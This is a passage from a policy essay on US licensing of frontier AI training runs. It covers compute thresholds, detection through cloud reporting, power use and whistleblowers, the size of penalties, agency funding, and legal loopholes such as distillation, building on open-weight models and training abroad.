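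Requiring cloud providers to check licenses and report usage would work well for detecting unlicensed training by Newco, which rents its chips, but not by an incumbent that owns its data centers. Google trains its models on chips it designs, in buildings it runs, so no outside provider would check its license or report its usage. To treat both fairly, the law should make owners file the same usage reports as cloud providers and have an outside auditor confirm them. It should also stop a provider that competes with Newco from repeatedly demanding more documents after seeing a valid license.

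Agencies can't demand customer records at will. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that let police inspect hotel guest registers on the spot, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they complied. An AI statute should give cloud providers the chance to seek that review before they hand over customer records.

### Power use

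An H100 draws about 700 watts, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts counting networking, cooling and the rest of the server. So 10,000 chips draw about 14 megawatts, about as much as 11,000 average American homes.

That much electricity doesn't stand out among data centers, so a utility that noticed Newco's cluster would have little reason to think it was unusual. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that a conventional data center uses 10 to 25 megawatts and that a large one built for AI can use 100 or more. American data centers together averaged about 20,000 megawatts in 2023, and the threshold run would have added less than a tenth of a percent to that.

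Much larger sites are easy to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that satellites can see them, they give off distinctive heat, and a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city. The agency could probably look without a warrant, since the Supreme Court let the Environmental Protection Agency photograph a chemical plant from the air in 1986. But companies rarely hide buildings this big, and a photograph doesn't show what the computers are doing.

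A data center's power use gives some clues about whether it is training a model. Pretraining tends to draw steady power day and night, while the power used to run a chatbot rises and falls with demand. The clues are weaker for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates text much as it does for customers, and for sites that do several kinds of work at once.

Power readings are more useful for confirming that a site has stopped. A data center without electricity can't be training anything, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests inspectors could check this by measuring the site's power draw, or possibly with thermal imaging. An agency could use the same method to enforce a stop order, as long as the building doesn't also run computers for a hospital or a bank.

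### Inspections and employees

An inspector inside a data center can count the chips, but the racks look much the same whether they are training a model or serving one. Telling the difference requires logs and someone who can interpret them. Routine inspections could cover known sites, while a "challenge" inspection would follow a specific suspicion. *International Agreements on AI Safety* compares challenge inspections to those under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors visit a site after another member raises a suspicion.

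A license can require its holder to accept inspections, but a company that never applied for one hasn't agreed to be inspected. The agency would usually need a warrant to inspect that company, because the Supreme Court allows warrantless inspections only in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and gun sales. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear agreements, inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. American law generally doesn't let the government punish a business for insisting on a warrant, so a similar rule for AI training should apply only after a judge has ordered the inspection.

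Employees can reveal what a company intends, which meters can't measure. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programs as simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows about an unlicensed run has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is 63 percent if 100 people know and 18 percent if 20 know. Real employees influence each other, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that large projects are much harder to keep secret than small ones.

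A statute should protect employees from being fired or sued under a confidentiality agreement for reporting unlicensed training. It could also pay them. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in successful cases worth more than $1 million. A fixed reward from public funds would be better for tips about AI start-ups, because a start-up that has spent everything on chips may have no money left to collect. The agency should also check a tip against cloud records before it stops a training run, since a rival or an angry former employee might make a false report.

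### Training across many sites

These methods work best when a run uses one large cluster, but researchers are finding ways to train models over slower connections between distant sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. Pretraining a model of that size on a trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the 10^26 threshold.

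The gap could close, and the same paper warns that regulators could lose the ability to detect frontier runs physically within a decade if the methods keep improving. Detection is also difficult, according to the paper, when a run involves several cloud providers that don't share information. A licensing law can partly address this by counting a run's total compute across all sites and requiring every provider to report to one agency. Using several sites isn't suspicious in itself. Google said in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across more than one data center.

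*The Closing Window* (2026) considers stronger responses. Governments could limit the memory of clusters that nobody monitors, or monitor smaller clusters, which would be more intrusive. They could ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, although skilled adversaries might get around this. They could also assign the search to intelligence agencies. In the United States, much of the burden would fall on universities and small companies that have no plans for a frontier model. I doubt a domestic license alone would justify that burden, because a start-up with investors, a payroll and a cloud contract is already fairly easy to find.

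### How large a fine would have to be

A company that cares only about money will obey a licensing law if the fine, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is larger than what it would gain by training without a license. If an early model is worth $3 billion to the company, the fine has to exceed $6 billion when the chance of getting caught is 50%, and $30 billion when it is 10%.

S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would fine developers at least $1 million a day if they stay out of its testing program or deploy without complying. If Congress set the same minimum for unlicensed training, a company with $70 billion in annual revenue, or about $192 million a day, would pay roughly half a percent of its revenue for each day of training. Over a 129-day run, the fine would total $129 million, about as much as renting the chips, so it would roughly double the cost of the run. A court could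 impose a larger fine, but the Senate text of the bill doesn't specify when it should.

The same fine would use up a start-up's $100 million in 100 days. That start-up couldn't afford a training run of 10^26 operations, but S. 2938 covers a developer once it takes steps toward such a run. The minimum fine is the same for withholding documents as for an illegal release. A flat daily fine can therefore ruin a small company for a paperwork violation while hardly affecting a large one that breaks the law on purpose. The law should set a much lower fine for late or incomplete filings.

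Fines based on revenue grow with the company. The EU's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company with $70 billion in revenue could be fined up to $2.1 billion. Newco has no sales, so it would face at most €15 million, less than 1 percent of its funding.

Every developer has training costs, however, and the final version of California's SB 1047 based its penalties on them. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing, which is only $12 million on a $123 million run. A fine of ten times the run's cost would be $1.2 billion, which is most of Newco's money but under 2 percent of the larger company's annual revenue. Congress could set the fine at a multiple of the run's cost or a percentage of revenue, whichever is higher.

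### Stopping a run before the model spreads

| Penalty | Company with $70 billion in revenue | Newco | Can it keep the model from spreading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of $1 million a day | Minor cost | Noticeable cost | Only if the company gives in |
| Percentage of revenue | Large cost | Little before it has sales | Only if the company gives in |
| Forced dissolution | Fatal, but courts may hesitate | Fatal | Not unless someone secures the parameters |
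| Prison | Strong personal threat | Strong personal threat | Only by deterring people beforehand |
| Court order to stop | Takes effect quickly | Takes effect quickly | Yes, if it comes before anyone copies the model |
| Deletion | Loses one model | May lose its only product | Yes, if no copies exist |

The dissolution penalty that Sanders and Casar propose would be hard to use against a company with millions of customers. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed during its 2002 prosecution over Enron, thousands of employees who had nothing to do with the case lost their jobs, and the Supreme Court later overturned the conviction. Officials would find it easier to dissolve Newco, but its model's parameters would still exist, and its creditors might want to sell them to recover their money. The statute should put the parameters under a court's control before anyone sells the company's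 assets.

Prison can deter a founder who wouldn't care if the company went bankrupt, but prosecutors would have to prove intent, which is difficult if the dispute is about how to count compute. Under S. 5616, a developer that never notified officials would risk a fine but not prison, because the prison term covers only the release of prohibited models, and officials can't prohibit a model until its developer has notified them. The summary by Sanders and Casar avoids this problem because its penalties cover anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bill's rules, so prosecutors wouldn't have to wait for a finished model.

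A court order is the best tool while a training run is under way. S. 5616 would let the Attorney General ask a federal court for "appropriate relief", which could include an order to stop. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary order without first hearing the other side, normally for up to 14 days. The statute should let the order cover the cloud provider too, since the provider can cut off access to the chips even if Newco refuses to stop.

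Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so stopping the chips isn't enough. A half-trained model may already be useful, and somebody could resume the run elsewhere. The order should cover every saved copy and require the company to seal them rather than delete them immediately, so that Newco could resume training if the agency turned out to be wrong. Newco would still lose money during the shutdown. At $4 an hour each, 10,000 idle B200s cost $960,000 a day, almost as much as the minimum fine in S. 2938, so the company should get a hearing within days.

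Courts and regulators can also order a developer to delete a model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made a photo app company, Everalbum, delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. But nobody can prove that no copy remains, so deletion is most reliable when officials have controlled the storage since the training run stopped. If the developer has already published the model's parameters, no penalty can recover the copies other people have made.

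### What the agency would need

The federal office closest to this work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funding this year at $15 million, a figure that includes part of a loan, and reports that UK AISI has more than three times the staff. UK AISI says it has over 100 technical employees.

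IFP, a think tank, estimates that the Center needs $26 million a year to do a limited version of its present tasks and $84 million to do all of them. Those tasks are mostly testing, standards and monitoring, not licensing. A House bill, H.R. 9363, would give the Center $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the Center will eventually need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

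At IFP's figure of $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overhead, the Center's $10 million would pay for 28 people and no computers. A licensing agency that received 40 applications a year and assigned five specialists to each for three months would need 50 reviewers. Adding 30 people to investigate unlicensed runs would bring staff costs to $28 million a year, and IFP's allowances for other overhead, contractors and computing would raise the total to about $36 million. This rough estimate is more than three times the Center's regular funding but less than a third of the cost of renting chips for one threshold run.

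The agency would also need secure computers, cut off from the internet, to test models that developers haven't released. A cluster of 64 B200s could run several copies of a very large model and would cost about $2.2 million a year at ordinary rental prices. A classified facility would cost more, but without one, a developer would have good reason to worry that handing over its model's parameters would make them easier to steal.

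Hiring may be harder than finding the money. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that experts who can test models can easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested recruiting them temporarily. Many would presumably come from incumbent developers and return to them afterward. They shouldn't review applications from their former employers' competitors, but the field is so small that this could exclude a large share of the staff.

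The Center cannot license anyone or make a developer hand over a model. Transformer reports that nobody in the government or at the AI companies is legally required to follow the Center's advice, and that its tests seem to have had little influence on the decision to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026. That month, officials told the Center to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By November it had no permanent director, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a reported plan to transfer three of the Center's senior officials to the White House. Supporters think closer ties could bring the Center more influence and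 money, but a licensing agency this close to the president could come under pressure to investigate some companies and leave others alone.

Even an independent agency might enforce the law unevenly if it were short of staff. Its investigators would probably begin with the cases that cloud providers sent them, which would mostly involve companies that rent chips, like Newco. Congress could require the agency to conduct a minimum number of random audits each year at companies that own their data centers, and to publish how many investigations it opened into each group.

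## How developers could avoid needing a license

A developer can also legally and openly avoid needing a license, for example by training a slightly smaller model or not releasing a large one. Whether this works often depends on a few words in the statute, and changing those words to prevent it usually means that some harmless developers need licenses too.

### Stopping just below the threshold

The bills with a 10^26 threshold cover only models trained with "greater than" 10^26 operations. How much a developer gives up by stopping just short of the threshold depends on how large a run it wanted. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of r each year, a developer that stays at T operations can match a larger run of C operations after ln(C/T) / ln(r) years. If it falls threefold each year, matching a run ten times larger takes about 2.1 years.

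| Run the developer wanted | Wait until 10^26 operations give the same result |
|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^26 | 1 month |
| 2 × 10^26 | 8 months |
| 5 × 10^26 | 18 months |
| 10^27 | 25 months |

A company whose training run would have ended just over the licensing threshold loses little by stopping below it, but a company that wants to lead the field would probably stay well behind if it did the same.

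A company content to follow the leaders can stay far below the 10^26-operation threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in April 2026 that it had trained its open-weight V4 Pro model, which has 49 billion active parameters, on more than 32 trillion tokens. By the usual formula (C = 6ND), pretraining took a little under 10^25 operations, about a tenth of the threshold.

Lawmakers can respond by requiring notice at a lower threshold than the one for a license. A developer planning a training run of more than 10^25 operations would file a form of a few pages and could then start without waiting for approval. Officials could see which developers were stopping just under the license limit, and the agency would hear about roughly twice as many models.

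Punishing avoidance itself is riskier. Sanders and Casar propose prison terms for attempts to "circumvent" their bill, but their summary doesn't define the word. A founder who chose a smaller training run on a lawyer's advice, to avoid needing a license, has arguably circumvented it. The statute should state that training below the threshold is lawful whatever the developer's reason.

### Building on an open-weight model

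A company that starts from a published model benefits from the compute another developer used to train it. The law therefore has to specify whether that compute counts when determining if the company needs a license.

Suppose a startup downloads an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. S. 5616, the 2024 Senate bill, refers to the "total quantity of compute power", which most naturally includes the operations used to train the base model. The House text of the FRONTIER Act counts the original training run and any later modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". That probably covers the startup too, although its lawyers could argue that Congress meant only a developer's own runs. California's SB 53 seems to leave the startup out. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026)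 describes a frontier developer under that law as one that intends to use 10^26 operations itself.

S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, covers anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system, but only if the system has already passed 10^26 operations. The bill has no rule for adding the operations used to train the original model to those a startup uses to modify it, so it may be unclear whether the startup's model meets the threshold. It doesn't define "substantially" either. The bill also covers anyone who "owns" such a system for use in commerce, which could conceivably include a business that has only downloaded a copy.

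Counting all training, however small, would impose the rules on developers they shouldn't cover. Under S. 5616, anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model is a developer, no matter how little computing they use. A hospital that spent an afternoon adapting a large open-weight model to its own records would have to follow the same red-teaming and cybersecurity standards as the company that built the model.

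Other lawmakers have dealt with this by setting a minimum amount of computing for the modification. Under California's vetoed SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to the California State Assembly analysis. The computing also had to be worth more than $10 million, according to Inside Global Tech. In the EU, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Those duties then cover only the modification, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

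The European fraction allows more added training as base models grow. A company could add 2 × 10^26 operations to a model trained with 9 × 10^26 and stay under a third, even though that is twice the size of a run that would need an American license. A fixed minimum avoids this. Under the rule in the last column below, a developer would need a license if the whole model passed 10^26 operations and the developer had added at least 10^25 of them. Adding that many would cost about $12 million at the B200 rental prices assumed for Newco, the hypothetical startup.

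| Case | Count only the developer's own compute | Count the base model too | Count the base, with a 10^25 minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital adds 10^21 operations to a 1.2 × 10^26 model | No license | License | No license |
| Startup adds 2 × 10^25 to a 9 × 10^25 model | No license | License | License |
| Startup adds 4 × 10^25 to a 10^25 model | No license | No license | No license |
| Newco trains a 1.1 × 10^26 model from scratch | License | License | License |

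The minimum should apply to everything a developer has added to a model, or it could make several additions of 9 × 10^24.

Some companies already add a lot of their own training to open-weight models. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes coding software, released Composer 2, which it acknowledged building on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A Cursor employee said that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base, with the rest coming from Cursor's training. Cursor reported coding scores close to those of the leading closed models. A law that ignored the base model's compute would still count most of the compute used for Composer 2, but it would miss a company that added only a little training to a very strong base.

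### Distillation from a stronger model

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). The student can learn from worked answers that would have taken far more compute to discover. No federal bill described here counts the teacher's training compute toward the student's total.

Training a model on another model's outputs can be extremely cheap. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about $14 of rented computing. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview, released four months earlier, on competition mathematics. But nearly all of the new model's ability came from its base model, whose pretraining had taken hundreds of thousands of times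 as much compute.

DeepSeek distilled its R1 model in January 2025 using about 800,000 examples. The 32-billion-parameter student model scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics contest, ahead of OpenAI's o1-mini at 63.6 and behind R1 at 79.8. It came less close to R1 on graduate-level science questions, where it trailed by more than nine points. A student can pass its teacher with further training, but the compute used for that training counts under the licensing rule.

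The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if its final training run cost more than $5 million. At the same B200 prices, $5 million buys about 4 × 10^24 operations. This threshold would have exempted academic projects like s1 and most small businesses.

The clause had several loopholes. It covered only "supervised learning", so a developer could have used the stronger model to score a student's attempts in reinforcement learning instead. It required the teacher to be "larger" than the student, but outsiders often don't know how large a closed model is. It also applied only to students of an original frontier model, so it didn't cover a model distilled from a distilled model.

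The bill left a bigger gap by applying its duties only to a "large developer", defined as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. A newcomer that distilled models for $6 million each would not have passed that total until its seventeenth. The final act, signed in December 2025, uses California's definition of a frontier model, according to Gluck, and that definition has no distillation clause.

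A federal licensing law could cover any developer that deliberately trains a model on a licensed model's outputs, by any method, and spends more than a set amount on the new model. The word "deliberately" matters because the public internet now contains so much AI-written text that almost every new model learns from older ones to some extent. Unless the spending threshold were fairly high, even a well-drafted clause would cover companies that buy synthetic examples to build a customer service tool. But a high threshold would exempt the low-cost distillations that are hardest to notice.

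The owner of a stronger model can sometimes stop an unlicensed developer from distilling it. Most commercial terms of service forbid using a model's outputs to build a competing model. These terms alone evidently don't prevent distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An American startup would be easier to sue than a Chinese developer.

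### Following the frontier or leading it

A company that relies on open-weight models and distillation is limited by the quality of the models available to it and by how much it can improve on them. Whether it could rival a government program therefore depends heavily on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

| Estimate | How far open-weight models trail closed ones |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025, average since 2023 | About 3 months |
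| DeepSeek, April 2026, on its own V4 Pro | 3 to 6 months |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, May 2026, on V4 Pro | About 8 months |

The government center's estimate of the lag may be higher partly because developers can tune a model for well-known public tests. DeepSeek also had an interest in reporting a short lag. All three estimates are more than six months old, and the lag may have changed since.

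These figures compare models that people outside the developer can use, but a government program might keep its best model secret. If that model were five months ahead of anything on sale, a startup that began with the best open-weight model would start eight to thirteen months behind the program, before it spent any time on improvements. The startup also couldn't distill the secret model without access to it.

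A startup like this would most likely stay behind the program. To overtake it, the startup would need either a much better training method or a great deal more training. That much more training would require a license if the base model's compute counted toward the licensing threshold. If it didn't count, the startup could get considerably further before it had to apply.

If the license is meant to prevent particular harms, an eight-month lag behind the leading developers is much less reassuring, because a model that can help build a weapon is just as dangerous when leading developers have had similar models for eight months. An American license also can't stop foreign companies from publishing strong models, and several of the best open-weight developers are Chinese.

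### Dividing the work

A company could also split its own project with a partner. Newco could train a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and sell it to a partner that adds 5 × 10^25. The finished model would have taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but neither company would have performed that many. Developers already train in stages for ordinary reasons. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by continuing to train an earlier model, and a new owner might do the same after a merger.

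The simplest remedy is to attach the running total to the model instead of the company. Whoever is about to push a model's total past 10^26, in this case Newco's partner, would need the license. The law should require Newco to give the buyer a statement of the compute used so far. Publishers of open-weight models often don't reveal how much data they used, so the law should also accept a reasonable estimate.

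A rule that counts by company needs a good definition of related companies. S. 2938 doesn't have one. The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates' revenue and spending when it sorts developers by size, but not their training compute. Its definition of an affiliate also seems to contain a drafting error, because each part requires control "through an intermediary". Read literally, the definition might exclude a parent that owns a subsidiary directly, with no intermediary. The California definition that Counsel Stack reproduces is clearer and covers a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another.

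A common-ownership test would still not cover independent companies that work together under a contract. New York's 2025 text defined a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert", and a federal law could borrow that phrase. That law would have to exclude ordinary suppliers. Otherwise, a company that only sold training data to Newco might share the duty to get a license.

A company could also train one model for coding and another for biology, each with 9 × 10^25 operations, and offer them as one product that sends each question to the better model. S. 2938 defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool", so the Energy Department could argue that the combined product is one system. The FRONTIER Act counts each foundation model separately. A rule that added up the operations for every model in a product would also cover a company that offers a dozen unrelated small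 models through one website. A fairer rule would add models together only if the developer trained them to work together or built them from the same parameters.

Congress could also forbid splitting a training run to avoid a license, much as federal law makes it a crime to break up cash deposits to avoid the report that banks file on amounts over $10,000. Prosecutors would have to prove that purpose, which would protect a company with a real commercial reason to train in stages. However, the rule would do little against a developer that leaves no written evidence of its motives.

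### Spending compute when the model runs

All of these bills measure the compute used in training. S. 2938 comes closest to counting other compute, because its definition of "computing power" includes what developers use to "deploy, and run" models. But the bill still covers a system only if it "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations, so running a system for longer wouldn't bring it under the bill.

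Using more compute to run a model can improve its results, but it is expensive. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5 percent when it used 172 times as much compute. A startup could improve an unlicensed model's results this way on a few important tasks. Doing so for millions of customers would be very expensive, and a rival with a stronger model could use extra compute too.

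The law could cover single projects instead of total usage, requiring notice when one customer or research team devotes more than, say, 10^24 operations to a single task. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, that is about 5 trillion generated tokens. Some drug discovery and engineering projects could reach this limit with no dangerous purpose, so notice seems more suitable than a license. The developer would have to decide what counts as one task, and a customer could divide a large project into smaller ones.

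### Keeping the model in-house

The deployment rules in both Senate bills cover only access "outside the custody of the developer", so they do not apply to in-house use. A company that refused to join S. 2938's testing program would still face a fine of at least $1 million a day, but the bill does not require it to stop using the model. A company that valued secrecy enough could choose to pay the $365 million a year, or more if a court imposed a larger fine.

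The phrase about custody causes problems even with ordinary products. When customers use a chatbot over the internet, the model stays on the developer's computers, so the developer could argue that it has given nobody access to a system outside its custody. A court would probably reject this argument, since the bill would otherwise miss most of the market, but the wording "to any person other than the developer's employees" would remove the doubt.

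A company could also build its whole business on in-house use, for example by selling software that its model writes or by using the model to trade shares. Safe Superintelligence said when it started in 2024 that its first product would be safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. A deployment license would not affect a company with that plan until it had built superintelligence.

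Developers' internal models are sometimes well ahead of the ones they sell. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it didn't plan to release anything that strong in mathematics for many months.

State bills have differed in how they treat in-house use of a model. Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that a July 2024 version of SB 1047 restricted commercial and public use but didn't mention private use, which left the status of in-house models unclear. New York's 2025 text covered in-house use by defining "deploy" as "to use a frontier model" or to make it available to others, with exceptions for training, developing and evaluating it. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amended act requires large developers to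 have a process for reviewing risks before they deploy a model or use it "extensively internally". This requirement doesn't oblige them to get anyone's permission.

A federal license could start from New York's 2025 definition. Developers have to run a model to find out whether it is safe, so the law must let them test it before they have a license. An exception for "developing" is more dangerous than one for testing. New York limited it to developing the frontier model itself. A looser version would let a company use an unlicensed model to build its successor, the internal use that matters most for rivalry with a government program. The exception should therefore cover only testing and repairing the model itself.

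Few harmless developers would be affected, because few of them will ever train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The main burden would fall on companies whose engineers use each new model informally as soon as it works. Congress could let a small number of named staff use the model while the license application is pending. It could also replace a word like "extensively" with a limit on the amount of computing used in-house, which developers can check in their own logs.

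### Training abroad

A startup that is denied a license in the United States might train in London or Abu Dhabi instead. Courts presume that federal statutes apply only within the country unless Congress clearly says otherwise, so a licensing law that does not mention foreign training may not cover it.

Congress can regulate Americans wherever they work if the law explicitly covers them. S. 5616 defines "United States person" to include citizens, permanent residents and American companies with their foreign branches. A British subsidiary would fall outside this definition because it is a separate company under British law. But the bill uses the definition only for checks on chip and cloud customers. Its rules for developers depend on whether a model is "accessible to users in the United States", so they would cover a foreign company with American customers but not an American company that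 trained abroad and sold only to foreigners. A training license should cover both US persons and models offered in the US market.

A rule for US persons would also affect American engineers at foreign companies that have never tried to avoid a license. Congress could exempt work in countries with a comparable license, as long as it defined "comparable" narrowly. Senator Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) shows how broad such a test can be. It would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without laws like those it would create in the US. Those laws would require federal approval of AI products before release, but also union jobs at data centers and local consent to their construction, so probably no country would qualify at first.

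The government can influence foreign training more through chips than through its power over people, because most of the best chips are American designs. Crowell & Moring reported in November 2026 that Congress might restrict AI chip exports before the session ended. Export limits can slow a startup that needs a new cluster abroad, but they have less effect on chips already there. Tighter limits would also hurt cloud providers in friendly countries that serve ordinary customers.

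A US license requirement can't reach a foreign company with foreign staff, chips from a non-American supplier and no American customers. Congress could forbid American businesses to use the company's models, but it couldn't stop the training. If the company published a model's parameters, people in the United States could download them within hours, and a ban on possessing them would be very hard to enforce against anyone who kept a copy on a private computer.
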